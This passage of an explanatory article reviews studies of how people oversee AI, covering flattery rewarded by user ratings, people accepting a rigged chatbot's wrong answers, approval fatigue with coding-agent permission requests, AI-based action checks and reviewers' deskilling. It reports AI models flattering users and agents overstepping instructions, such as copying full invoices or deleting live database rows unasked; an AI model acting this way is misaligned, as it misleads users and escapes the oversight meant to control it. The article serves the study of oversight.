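ln(55/45) ≈ 0.20

The flattering reply scores slightly higher, and training makes the chatbot more likely to produce higher-scoring replies. If nothing counteracted this, the chatbot would end up flattering everyone, including the 45 people who preferred honesty.

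User approval is a form of human oversight because users' ratings help determine what the AI does next. Unlike a human in the loop, users rate a reply after reading it, so the rating can't stop that reply from doing harm. Most users also judge whether the reply pleased them rather than check it for errors.

Flattery can also make people less critical of the model they are judging. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people who received flattering replies trusted the model more, and they were no less likely than others to describe it with words such as "objective" and "fair". If they had been rating the model for a company, they would have given it a better score because it flattered them. A model trained on such scores would flatter more, and its users might become even less critical when they rated the next one. Nobody has observed this whole cycle in a deployed product, but there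 is experimental evidence that flattery increases approval, and this kind of training rewards approval.

Public complaints and changes in training can interrupt the cycle. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o after the public complained that it was too sycophantic, so people do object when flattery is obvious. Companies also train models on written principles and artificial examples, which can count against a reply that users would like. But this training doesn't fully solve the problem. When Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, it still sometimes preferred the reply with more potential to weaken the user's own judgment.

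The usefulness of a rating depends on what the person wanted. People who wanted comfort are the best judges of whether the chatbot helped, because feeling comforted is much of the point. But if someone asks whether they owe their sister an apology, a pleasant answer may be wrong, and they may not find out until long after they have rated it.

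## Do people notice when the AI is wrong?

People often don't notice when the AI is wrong. When researchers made a chatbot give wrong answers, people who consulted it accepted about three in four of them. Teachers did less to correct an unfairly low mark when they thought an AI had given it, and most paid testers approved a dangerous command during a coding session. People usually reject wrong output somewhat more often than right output, so their checks have some value. But they also reject some right answers, and if the AI is accurate enough, these wrong rejections can outnumber the errors they catch.

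### People using a chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) describes three experiments in which 1,372 people worked on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 359 people each tried seven puzzles in a university laboratory. Some worked alone (121), and the rest (238) could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give and briefly explain either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random. People consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

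People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, including puzzles on which they didn't consult it. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5%, about 14 percentage points, is a better measure of the harm than the 79.8%, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer without any help.

Having the chatbot also made people more confident, even though about half of its answers were wrong. On a scale from 0 to 100, people with the chatbot rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0 on average, compared with 65.3 for people working alone. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not measurably less confident than those who got fewer.

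Shaw and Nave also report that people accepted 73.2% of the wrong answers they received. This is lower than 79.8% because it pools all three experiments, including one in which some people had extra reasons to be careful.

| Group | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% |
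| Experiment 3, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Experiment 3, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

The plain average of the last column is about 73%. Without the bottom row, it would be about 77%.

In the third experiment, with 450 people, a randomly chosen group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and found out immediately whether each answer was right. People in this group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback. They also rejected fewer of its right answers, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious.

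Yet people with payment and feedback still did much worse when the chatbot was wrong than when they had no chatbot. Everyone in this experiment attempted one puzzle without it. People with payment and feedback got that puzzle right 64.2% of the time, but solved only 45.5% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong. The figures for the other group were 42.4% and 30.7%. Payment and feedback seem to have made people better at the puzzles in general, without narrowing the gap.

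Since participants received both the payment and the feedback, the experiment can't show which helped. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a bonus for accuracy but no feedback, and the bonus made no meaningful difference to how many errors they caught. The bonus was only £0.75 and went only to the most accurate tenth, so it may have been too weak an incentive. But the feedback may also have helped more than the payment, because it showed people that the chatbot was unreliable. Outside an experiment, people often get no such feedback.

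People seem to learn little from AI errors that no one points out to them. Beck and colleagues made the AI's first three figures all correct for some participants and all wrong for others. Both groups then did about equally well on the next seven. In the original experiments on algorithm aversion, by contrast, people saw how far off the model had been and became less willing to rely on it.

A real chatbot would rarely get such simple puzzles wrong, so people who had used one before had good reason to trust its answers. On other work, being wrong half the time is less far-fetched. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026), researchers had three leading AI systems grade over 750 undergraduate essays, and the systems matched the degree class awarded by humans only about half the time. (Human markers can also be wrong, so not every mismatch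 is the AI's mistake.)

Even Shaw and Nave's rigged chatbot helped people on average. If it is right with probability *p*, people with access to it do as well as people working alone when:

*p* × 71.0 + (1 − *p*) × 31.5 = 45.8

This gives *p* ≈ 0.36, so a chatbot that is right more than 36% of the time would raise their scores if they used it in the same way. Accepting its answers can therefore be a sensible way to solve more puzzles, but people who do so will catch few of its errors. They have even less reason to check a chatbot that is wrong once in a hundred answers, and may be no more likely to catch that one error.

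People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who did better on a short reasoning test were less likely to. Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles, so the trust people reported may partly reflect how they had just used the chatbot. But Beck and colleagues measured attitudes toward AI a week before their task and found a similar pattern.

### Teachers correcting a mark

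*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested 1,339 Greek teachers on the kind of work they mark professionally. Each teacher saw a student's exercise in a suitable subject, with an incorrect mark of 5 out of 10. In the harsh version, four of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. The teachers also saw a list of which answers were correct.

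The researchers told teachers, at random, that either a colleague or an AI had given the mark, and asked what mark the work deserved. They measured how far each teacher's answer was from the fair mark.

| Mark shown | Average distance, colleague's label | Average distance, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

After accounting for differences such as the teachers' age, subject and county, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased the distance for harsh marks by 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22%. Without those adjustments, the averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%.

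The label made no measurable difference for lenient marks. The estimated difference was −0.11 points, with an interval from −0.63 to 0.41, so the difference could still be as large as it was for harsh marks. But a combined analysis found that the label had more effect on harsh marks than on lenient ones.

Teachers made substantial errors whether they thought the mark came from an AI or a colleague. The original mark was three points off, and even those who thought a colleague had given a harsh mark ended up 1.38 points from the fair one on average. Some may have disagreed that every answer deserved two points. But many probably stayed close to 5 because that was the mark they were shown, and this tendency would affect human oversight of other humans too.

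The label's effect on harsh marks was clearest among teachers under 51 (0.46 points), those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.44), humanities teachers (0.53) and those who considered themselves good with technology (0.49). It was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science teachers and those less confident with technology. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou calls this worrying because the people who promote AI in schools may be the least likely to catch its errors. The evidence that these groups differ is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect, because some of the confidence intervals overlap.

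This experiment is more direct evidence than the link Beck and colleagues found between attitudes and error-catching, because teachers were randomly assigned to think they were correcting an AI. The exercise and the mark were the same, so believing that an AI had given the harsh mark caused the weaker correction, unless the result arose by chance, which is unlikely.

It is less clear why that belief mattered. Megalokonomou's explanation is that people take strictness as a sign of competence. In the researchers' analysis, teachers' ratings of the marker's ability accounted for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks. However, teachers gave those ratings after choosing their own mark, so they may have been justifying their choice. On average, they also rated the AI as less able than the colleague, even when it was harsh, though the gap was smaller than when it was lenient. That fits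 poorly with the idea that they deferred to the AI because they thought it was more able.

These teachers weren't enthusiastic about AI marking either. Their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to 5. Being generally reluctant to use AI evidently doesn't guarantee that someone will correct its mistakes.

The list of correct answers made the fair mark quite easy to work out, so lack of knowledge can't explain much of the result. A teacher marking a pile of real essays would have no such list and would be more tired, but would also know the students and might mark more carefully.

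### People approving an agent's actions

An AI agent carries out tasks by running commands, sending messages or changing files. Many agents ask a person to approve such actions first.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with the company's coding agent. An outside firm recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but weren't told which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval request. The testers were working in a test environment, and nothing dangerous would run if they approved it.

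Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. An automated check that uses an AI model to review the agent's actions blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the check disagreed, so the rest of the table can be calculated.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester stopped it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

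If every command had needed approval from both the tester and the check, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. That is only about half a percentage point more than the check alone would have stopped, because the testers stopped just 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, or 5%.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people become less attentive after approving many requests that are almost all harmless. Some of the drop could also occur because testers who approve everything quickly may get through more requests and so be overrepresented late in the sessions.

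Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated check the default in its product. The results also cover only dangerous commands, so they don't show how often the check would have blocked harmless ones, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

The testers may have been less careful than people working on their own projects, because they had no files of their own to lose and may have assumed that a test environment was safe. In interviews and a survey, *Let the Agent Do It?* found that how software practitioners monitored agents depended on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and practical factors such as time and fatigue. People working on their own projects have more at stake but may also be more rushed. So the 13.6% is good evidence that people can miss a clearly dangerous command, but not an estimate of how often they do so at work.

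People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 Americans who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The 34 who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond what they had asked for and allowed 94.1% of those the task required.

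Several differences could explain the higher rate. Seven of the 18 actions overstepped the task, so participants had frequent reminders to pay attention. They also read descriptions in plain language instead of computer commands, and had far fewer requests to get through than some of Anthropic's testers.

The two rates also don't measure quite the same thing. In Yan's experiment, 88% of this group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked it to call, but many people might welcome it, so participants may have noticed that the call was outside the task and approved it anyway. That explanation is less plausible for the 35% who let the agent read private messages, or the 35% who let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

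Sometimes even an attentive person can't catch an error because the approval request doesn't show it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that these requests show commands instead of their effects on files. For example, a command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the script.

### Why explanations and extra research often fail

If people miss errors because they know too little, giving them reasons or time to investigate should help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Confirmation Bias* as part of research on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

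Researchers hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then read an answer and argument from GPT-4, a model from 2023, knowing that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and revised their estimates. After researching the question online for about 20 minutes, without other AI, they gave a final estimate.

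GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. After their research, participants were more confident in its answers on average, even when those answers were wrong. Successful research should have made them less confident in the wrong answers. Their confidence did rise less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they could tell them apart to some extent.

Their comments suggest that many became more confident because they had found nothing that contradicted the AI. One, struggling with a legal question, wrote "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

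Finding no contradiction is evidence for an answer only if the search would probably have found one. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and research exposes a wrong answer with probability *s* but never seems to contradict a right one. If someone finds no contradiction, then:

chance that the AI is right = 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × (1 − *s*))

If an AI's answer has a 75% chance of being right, and an expert who would catch 80% of wrong answers checks it and finds no error, the chance rises to about 94%. When a beginner who would catch only 10% of wrong answers finds no error, it rises to about 77%, so a beginner who becomes as confident as the expert is far too confident.

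All this research didn't help participants do better than the AI. Each spent 20 minutes per question, about 16 hours in total, and got roughly 74% of the answers right. They would have got 75% right by accepting every answer from GPT-4.

Half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, but they did no better than the others. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts judged only 39% of its suggestions likely to lead a beginner towards the right one. An AI that misunderstands a problem may also be bad at helping people find its mistake.

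Earlier work had been more encouraging. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk to a language model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on factual questions, people who got the right answer had exchanged fewer messages with the model. This may be because people talked for longer about harder questions, but it also fits a strategy of answering when they knew the answer and trusting the model when they didn't. That strategy improves results without anyone detecting the model's errors, and it stops helping once the model can answer every question the person can.

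Explanations can also change which outputs people reject without making them better at spotting errors. ScienceBlog's *AI Decision Explanations May Not Improve Human Oversight, Study Finds* describes an experiment led by Maria De-Arteaga at the University of Texas at Austin. An AI guessed from online biographies whether people were teachers or professors, and participants could override its guesses. The explanations highlighted words relevant to the job for some participants and words related to gender for others.

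Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the explanation highlighted gender, presumably because they suspected bias, but those overrides were no more accurate than the others. People who saw only job-related words highlighted often assumed that the AI had no gender bias, though an AI can be biased even when the explanation doesn't show it. Neither kind of explanation made people more accurate than having no explanation.

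Information about what an AI has done may be more useful than its reasons for being right. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the full invoices into a file and later asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the file name look fine, so the user can discover the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

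Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers approve or refuse actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request.

| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
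| The same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Volunteers with the full log approved far fewer unsafe actions than those with a short description. Spelling out the consequence may have helped further, but each group had only 20 people, so that difference could be due to chance.

These facts came from a separate record of the agent's actions, so volunteers didn't have to rely on the agent's own account. They could also compare the facts with a clear instruction, whereas Recchia and colleagues' participants had to judge a legal or medical argument. Similarly, other research that Hossain and colleagues cite found that explanations increase over-reliance unless they make an answer easier to verify. However, they also cite a 2026 experiment in which a better display of an agent's steps helped people find errors faster but gave them more false confidence.

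No display can fully make up for missing knowledge. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong place in the table, but only 31% of errors they couldn't recognise without understanding the rules for counting emissions. Each kind of error appeared in few tables, so the exact rates may not generalise, but people were clearly better at comparing two numbers than at applying an unfamiliar rule.

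People may also notice an error and not report it. Beck and colleagues made rejecting a figure more work than accepting it by requiring participants to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. With this requirement, participants rejected fewer figures, including fewer wrong ones.

### When people reject AI that is right

People also override AI when it is right, and the lack of knowledge that lets them accept wrong figures can also cause this mistake. In one of Beck and colleagues' tables, the AI's figure was correct, but to see why, participants had to know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from electricity. Only 21% handled it correctly.

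Time pressure may have a similar effect. In a study by Shaw and Nave, people who had 30 seconds per puzzle followed 67.4% of the chatbot's right answers and 72.3% of its wrong ones. They showed no sign of telling the two apart, though some apparent rejections may have come from people who ran out of time.

Mistaken rejections matter more as AI becomes more accurate, because there are more right answers to reject. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 900 are right. If people reject right and wrong answers at the rates in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, they will:

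- reject 900 × 0.073 ≈ 66 right answers
- reject 100 × 0.202 ≈ 20 wrong answers

Even if they replaced all 20 wrong answers with right ones, they would finish with 854 right answers, compared with 900 if they accepted everything. At these rates, rejecting answers reduces the number of right answers once the chatbot is right more than about 73% of the time. Real rates would probably change with the chatbot's accuracy, but Recchia and colleagues found the same kind of loss in a preliminary experiment with 192 people and an older model. The model alone got 75% of the answers right, and people who discussed the questions with it got 69%.

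This calculation treats every mistake as equally serious, which suits puzzles better than agents. Refusing a harmless command may delay someone by a minute, while approving a dangerous one could destroy a company's database. The volunteers who saw the consequences spelled out refused 14.2% of safe actions, compared with 8.3% of those who saw a short description. If half of all actions were unsafe, as in the experiment, those extra refusals would be a small drawback compared with stopping many more unsafe actions. If only one in 1,000 were unsafe, then for every 1,000 actions they would refuse about 59 more safe ones and stop about 0.3 more unsafe ones on average. Whether that was worthwhile would depend on how much damage the unsafe actions could do.

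## How do human checks weaken as trust grows?

People have little reason to look closely at the work of an AI that is usually right, and when they look less closely, they miss the errors that would have made them more careful. Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent are less likely than new users to approve its actions one by one, and recruiters in an experiment spent less time on each decision when they had a more accurate AI. The evidence that people also lose the skill to check is mixed. It is also unclear how much of the decline in checking comes from trust rather than from having too much to check or from how companies design their products.

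### How fewer checks make an AI look better

The process has roughly seven steps:

1. The AI is right nearly every time someone checks it.
2. People check less often or less carefully.
3. They find fewer errors.
4. The AI seems more reliable than before.
5. They let it do more without asking.
6. Their employer, or the company that makes the AI, turns this into the default for everyone.
7. People do less of the work themselves and get worse at spotting mistakes.

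As people get worse at spotting the AI's mistakes, they find even fewer of them, so the AI seems even more reliable. Each study below covers only one or two of these steps.

An AI can seem to improve without changing. Suppose it makes an error in 20 of every 1,000 actions, and a reviewer catches half the errors in the actions they review.

| | Reviewing everything | Reviewing a fifth |
|---|---|---|
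| Actions reviewed | 1,000 | 200 |
| Errors among them | 20 | 4 |
| Errors found | 10 | 2 |
| Errors that get through | 10 | 18 |

The reviewer now finds 2 errors per 1,000 actions instead of 10, so the AI looks five times as reliable. But it still makes 20 errors per 1,000 actions, and the reviewer now misses 18 of them instead of 10.

A careful reviewer could avoid this mistake by dividing the errors found by the number of actions reviewed, which gives 1% both times (10/1,000 and 2/200). But that doesn't help if they still look at everything and just pay less attention:

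errors found = actions × error rate × share reviewed × catch rate

If an AI gets 20 of 1,000 actions wrong, someone who glances at all 1,000 and catches a tenth of the errors finds 2. Because they reviewed every action, they may think the AI's error rate is 2 in 1,000. To correct that estimate, they would need to know what share of errors they catch, which is hard to learn in ordinary work because nobody counts the errors they miss.

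The illusion can also reinforce itself. If the reviewer responds to the apparent improvement by again cutting their reviews to a fifth, they will check 40 of every 1,000 actions and find 0.4 errors on average, so about two in three batches of 1,000 actions will seem error-free.

The process can be interrupted when a reviewer learns about a mistake they missed, for example because a program crashes or a customer complains. This happens more in software, where people can run tests, than in hiring, where a company rarely finds out how good the rejected candidates were.

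AI models also improve, and checking them less may then be sensible. But a reviewer who finds fewer errors can't tell from that alone whether the AI has improved or their checking has got worse.

### What users of a coding agent do

The best evidence from everyday use comes from Claude Code, the coding agent in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. Until August 2026, it asked users by default to approve each command or file change, but they could approve everything automatically. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of their sessions, while people with 750 sessions did it in over 40%.

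Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in 1,000 turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models fully explain it.

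Users who still received approval requests rarely refused them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of requests, and Anthropic reported 97% in August. If the two figures cover similar users and requests, refusals fell from 7% to 3%. People did not necessarily become careless, because a better agent would make fewer requests that deserve refusal. It is more concerning that the paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

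Many users had also given the agent standing permission to act. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking for approval. Most of these rules were very broad. About 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers practically equivalent, such as allowing any Python program, which can delete files just as a direct command can. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. Approval requests were switched off from the start in 25% of interactive sessions.

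From 14 August, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans defaulted to the AI-based check that had outperformed the paid testers. Users who had chosen another setting could keep it, and large organisations had more time to decide. In October, Anthropic announced that the check would also become the default in most of its other apps. A year earlier, the default had been to ask users to approve every command.

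### Has oversight gone, or moved?

These figures may mean that people are giving up on oversight. They refuse almost none of the agent's requests, write rules so broad that it can do nearly anything, and increasingly turn the requests off.

Anthropic suggests instead that people replace one kind of oversight with another. New users approve each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Approving every step may be a poor use of attention if nearly all are harmless, and a person who watches the whole task may notice problems that no single request would reveal. Users also reject the agent's plans far more often than its individual requests, so they evidently still examine some of what it proposes.

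The rise in interruptions is weaker support for this view than it seems. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing a request, whereas someone who has switched requests off has to interrupt. Interruptions would therefore rise even if people became no more watchful. If sessions of both kinds have similar numbers of turns, the switch could explain the entire rise if people interrupted 1% of turns when approving each action and 21% when approving automatically:

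- new users: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%
- experienced users: 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%

That gap is large enough that experienced users probably had other reasons to interrupt as well. They may, as Anthropic mentions, attempt harder tasks that need more human input.

People's reasons for interrupting also matter. The most common, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 14% when the person had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Some of the corrections may have prevented serious harm, but most interruptions seem to be about getting the work done. (The agent's own model, Claude, sorted the interruptions into these categories.)

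To decide between the two interpretations, we would need to know what share of harmful actions experienced users stop. An interruption rate doesn't measure this share, because it leaves out the harmful actions that nobody noticed.

The closest available evidence is Anthropic's comparison of manual approval with the automated check, in sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. People had chosen their own settings, and the sample included only flagged sessions, so other differences may explain part of the gap. The comparison also doesn't cover experienced users who watch an agent that has no automated check.

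Since the default changed, another AI has taken over much of the oversight from people, a shift that neither interpretation quite describes. The automated check adds a safeguard for users who had allowed every command, because it suspends the broadest standing permissions while it is on. But it may be a step back for those who read every request carefully. An early version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent exceeded what users had authorised, and Anthropic acknowledged that careful reviewers would arguably be worse off.

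The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. But someone who has left reviewing to software for months may have lost the habit by the time one comes up.

### Why people miss rare errors

People are bad at finding things that rarely appear. Wolfe and colleagues described this in 2005 for visual search, the task of finding a target among other objects, and researchers now call it the low-prevalence effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear 10% of the time or less. A good AI makes errors even less often, in 2% of actions in the example above.

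Very rare targets seem to be especially easy to miss. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, which may explain part of the difference. People who review AI also get little practice at recognising its most unusual mistakes, because they seldom see them.

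When targets are rare, people miss more of them and also raise fewer false alarms. This suggests that they want stronger evidence before they report a target, and that they give up searching sooner (Cox, 2026, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*).

Wanting stronger evidence can be reasonable. Standard decision theory says that a reviewer should object to an action when:

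strength of evidence > (chance it is fine / chance it is wrong) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The strength of evidence here is how many times more likely the reviewer would be to see it if the action were wrong than if it were fine. If half of all actions are wrong, and missed errors and false alarms are equally bad, any strength above 1 is enough to justify flagging the action. If only 2% are wrong, the threshold rises to 0.98/0.02 = 49, so a reviewer who lets doubtful cases through may be minimising their total number of mistakes. But if missing an error is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls back to 1, and a reviewer who still lets doubtful cases through is being far too lenient.

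Some misses apparently happen simply because people get used to answering "nothing there" quickly, and sometimes realise a moment too late that they saw something. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many misses disappeared when people could correct their last response. Someone who clicks "approve" dozens of times an hour could easily make the same mistake, and can't take the click back if the command has already deleted a folder.

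Trying harder may not be enough to find rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* also describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tested, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. The only one that helped people find more rare targets was mixing in short periods when targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it caused more false alarms.

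These experiments suggest why attention fails when errors are rare. Their miss rates may not apply to people who supervise AI, because judging whether a command is safe requires more knowledge and thought than finding an object in a picture.

### When a better AI gets less attention

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people put in less effort when their AI is more accurate. 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview. They had to judge applicants only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adults that included a maths test, so there was a right answer for each one.

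Recruiters worked without AI or with one of three versions, which were right about 75%, 85% or 100% of the time. Dell’Acqua assigned the versions at random and told recruiters how accurate theirs was. The recruiters practised on 12 applications and were told whether they had been right, then assessed the remaining 32 without feedback. They received their usual hourly fee and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

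People given the 85% accurate AI spent less time on each application, opened fewer of its sections, and followed the AI's advice more often than people given the 75% accurate version. The difference was clearer for time than for sections opened. Because the versions were assigned at random, either the AI's higher accuracy or Dell'Acqua's description of it caused these differences, unless they arose by chance.

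Dell'Acqua explains this with a model in which a person can either accept the AI's answer or make an effort and get the right one. In a simplified version, suppose the person gains 1 from a right decision and loses 0.2 by making the effort. With the 75% AI, the effort removes a 25% chance of error, so the person makes it and every decision is right. With the 85% AI, the effort removes only a 15% chance of error, so the person accepts the AI's answer and is wrong 15% of the time. The better AI leads to worse decisions, even though the person chose sensibly given the effort involved.

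The recruiters' results don't fit this story as well. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the 75%-accurate AI and 74.4% with the 85%-accurate one. The last two figures are too close to show which AI helped more. Recruiters with the less accurate AI did clearly better only on a ten-point measure that also included their confidence, and Collins considers even that evidence weak.

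Human effort also didn't guarantee a right answer, although the model assumes it does. Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI got about 24 of the 32 applications right, and would have got about 27 right by accepting all of its advice. They must have rejected a lot of good advice, so in this task they would have done better to check the applications even less carefully.

Collins also points out that the recruiters were given different descriptions of the two AIs. They read that the better one had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and that the other had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". They may have reacted to these words more than to the percentages. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would appear in a repeat of the experiment, but is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

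The result for effort matters most here because it suggests that people check a more reliable AI less carefully. But the experiment is poor evidence that they would make better decisions with a worse AI.

### Trust, workload or product design?

The evidence shows that people with more exposure to an AI check its individual actions less, but it doesn't show that they do so because they have come to prefer AI.

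Claude Code's default settings may explain part of the change. Everyone started with the default, which requires approval for each action, so users who always disliked the requests would still have approved actions one by one until they found the setting for automatic approval. Automatic approval would then become more common with experience even if nobody's trust had grown.

Automatic approval could be more common among users with 750 sessions even if nobody changed their settings, because people who approve automatically may be more likely to keep using the product. Suppose 20 of every 100 new users always approve automatically and the other 80 never do. If 15 of the first group and 22 of the second reach 750 sessions, the share who approve automatically rises from 20% to about 41%. This is an extreme case, and many people surely do change their settings, but figures that pool all users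 at each level of experience can't show how many.

Workload may matter as much as trust. Anthropic also studied agents that other companies had built with its models. People had some involvement in 87% of the agents' actions in the simplest tasks, compared with 67% in the most complex ones. A likely reason is that complex tasks have too many steps for a person to approve each one. If trust alone decided how much people checked, we might expect them to check complex tasks more, because more can go wrong. Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code, adopted the automated check because its engineers were so tired of approval requests that they had begun to bypass them.

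The paid testers' behavior is further evidence that people can check AI less without preferring it. They hadn't chosen to use the agent, yet they stopped fewer dangerous commands later in a session. The Greek teachers were, on average, reluctant to use AI marking, so enthusiasm for it can't explain all of their weak corrections.

Dell'Acqua's experiment is the best evidence that trust causes people to check less, because all the recruiters had the same number of applications and used the same website. But it looked at whether they believed the AI was accurate, not whether they liked it or would have chosen it over a colleague. Someone may dislike an AI and still stop checking it because it is nearly always right.

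Researchers could separate these causes by giving people the same agent, telling only some of them that it is very reliable, and varying how many requests each person has to answer. They could then plant errors and compare how often each group catches them. If the number of requests turns out to be the main problem, warning people not to trust AI will do little good.

### Losing the skill to check

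In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people to handle unusual situations while taking away the routine work they need to keep their skills. Bangor University applies this to the safety drivers in London's new self-driving taxis. The better the car drives, the less practice its safety driver gets for when they have to take over.

Professionals who review documents could have the same problem. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them. The lawyer may gradually lose the ability to notice what a contract leaves out. This argument is plausible but isn't based on measurement.

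The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark possible ones on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

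Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648. This drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers accounted for the patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each performed over 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

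The study has serious limits, because the researchers did not assign the before and after periods at random. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, even excluding the first 100 at each centre after the AI arrived. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this gap important.

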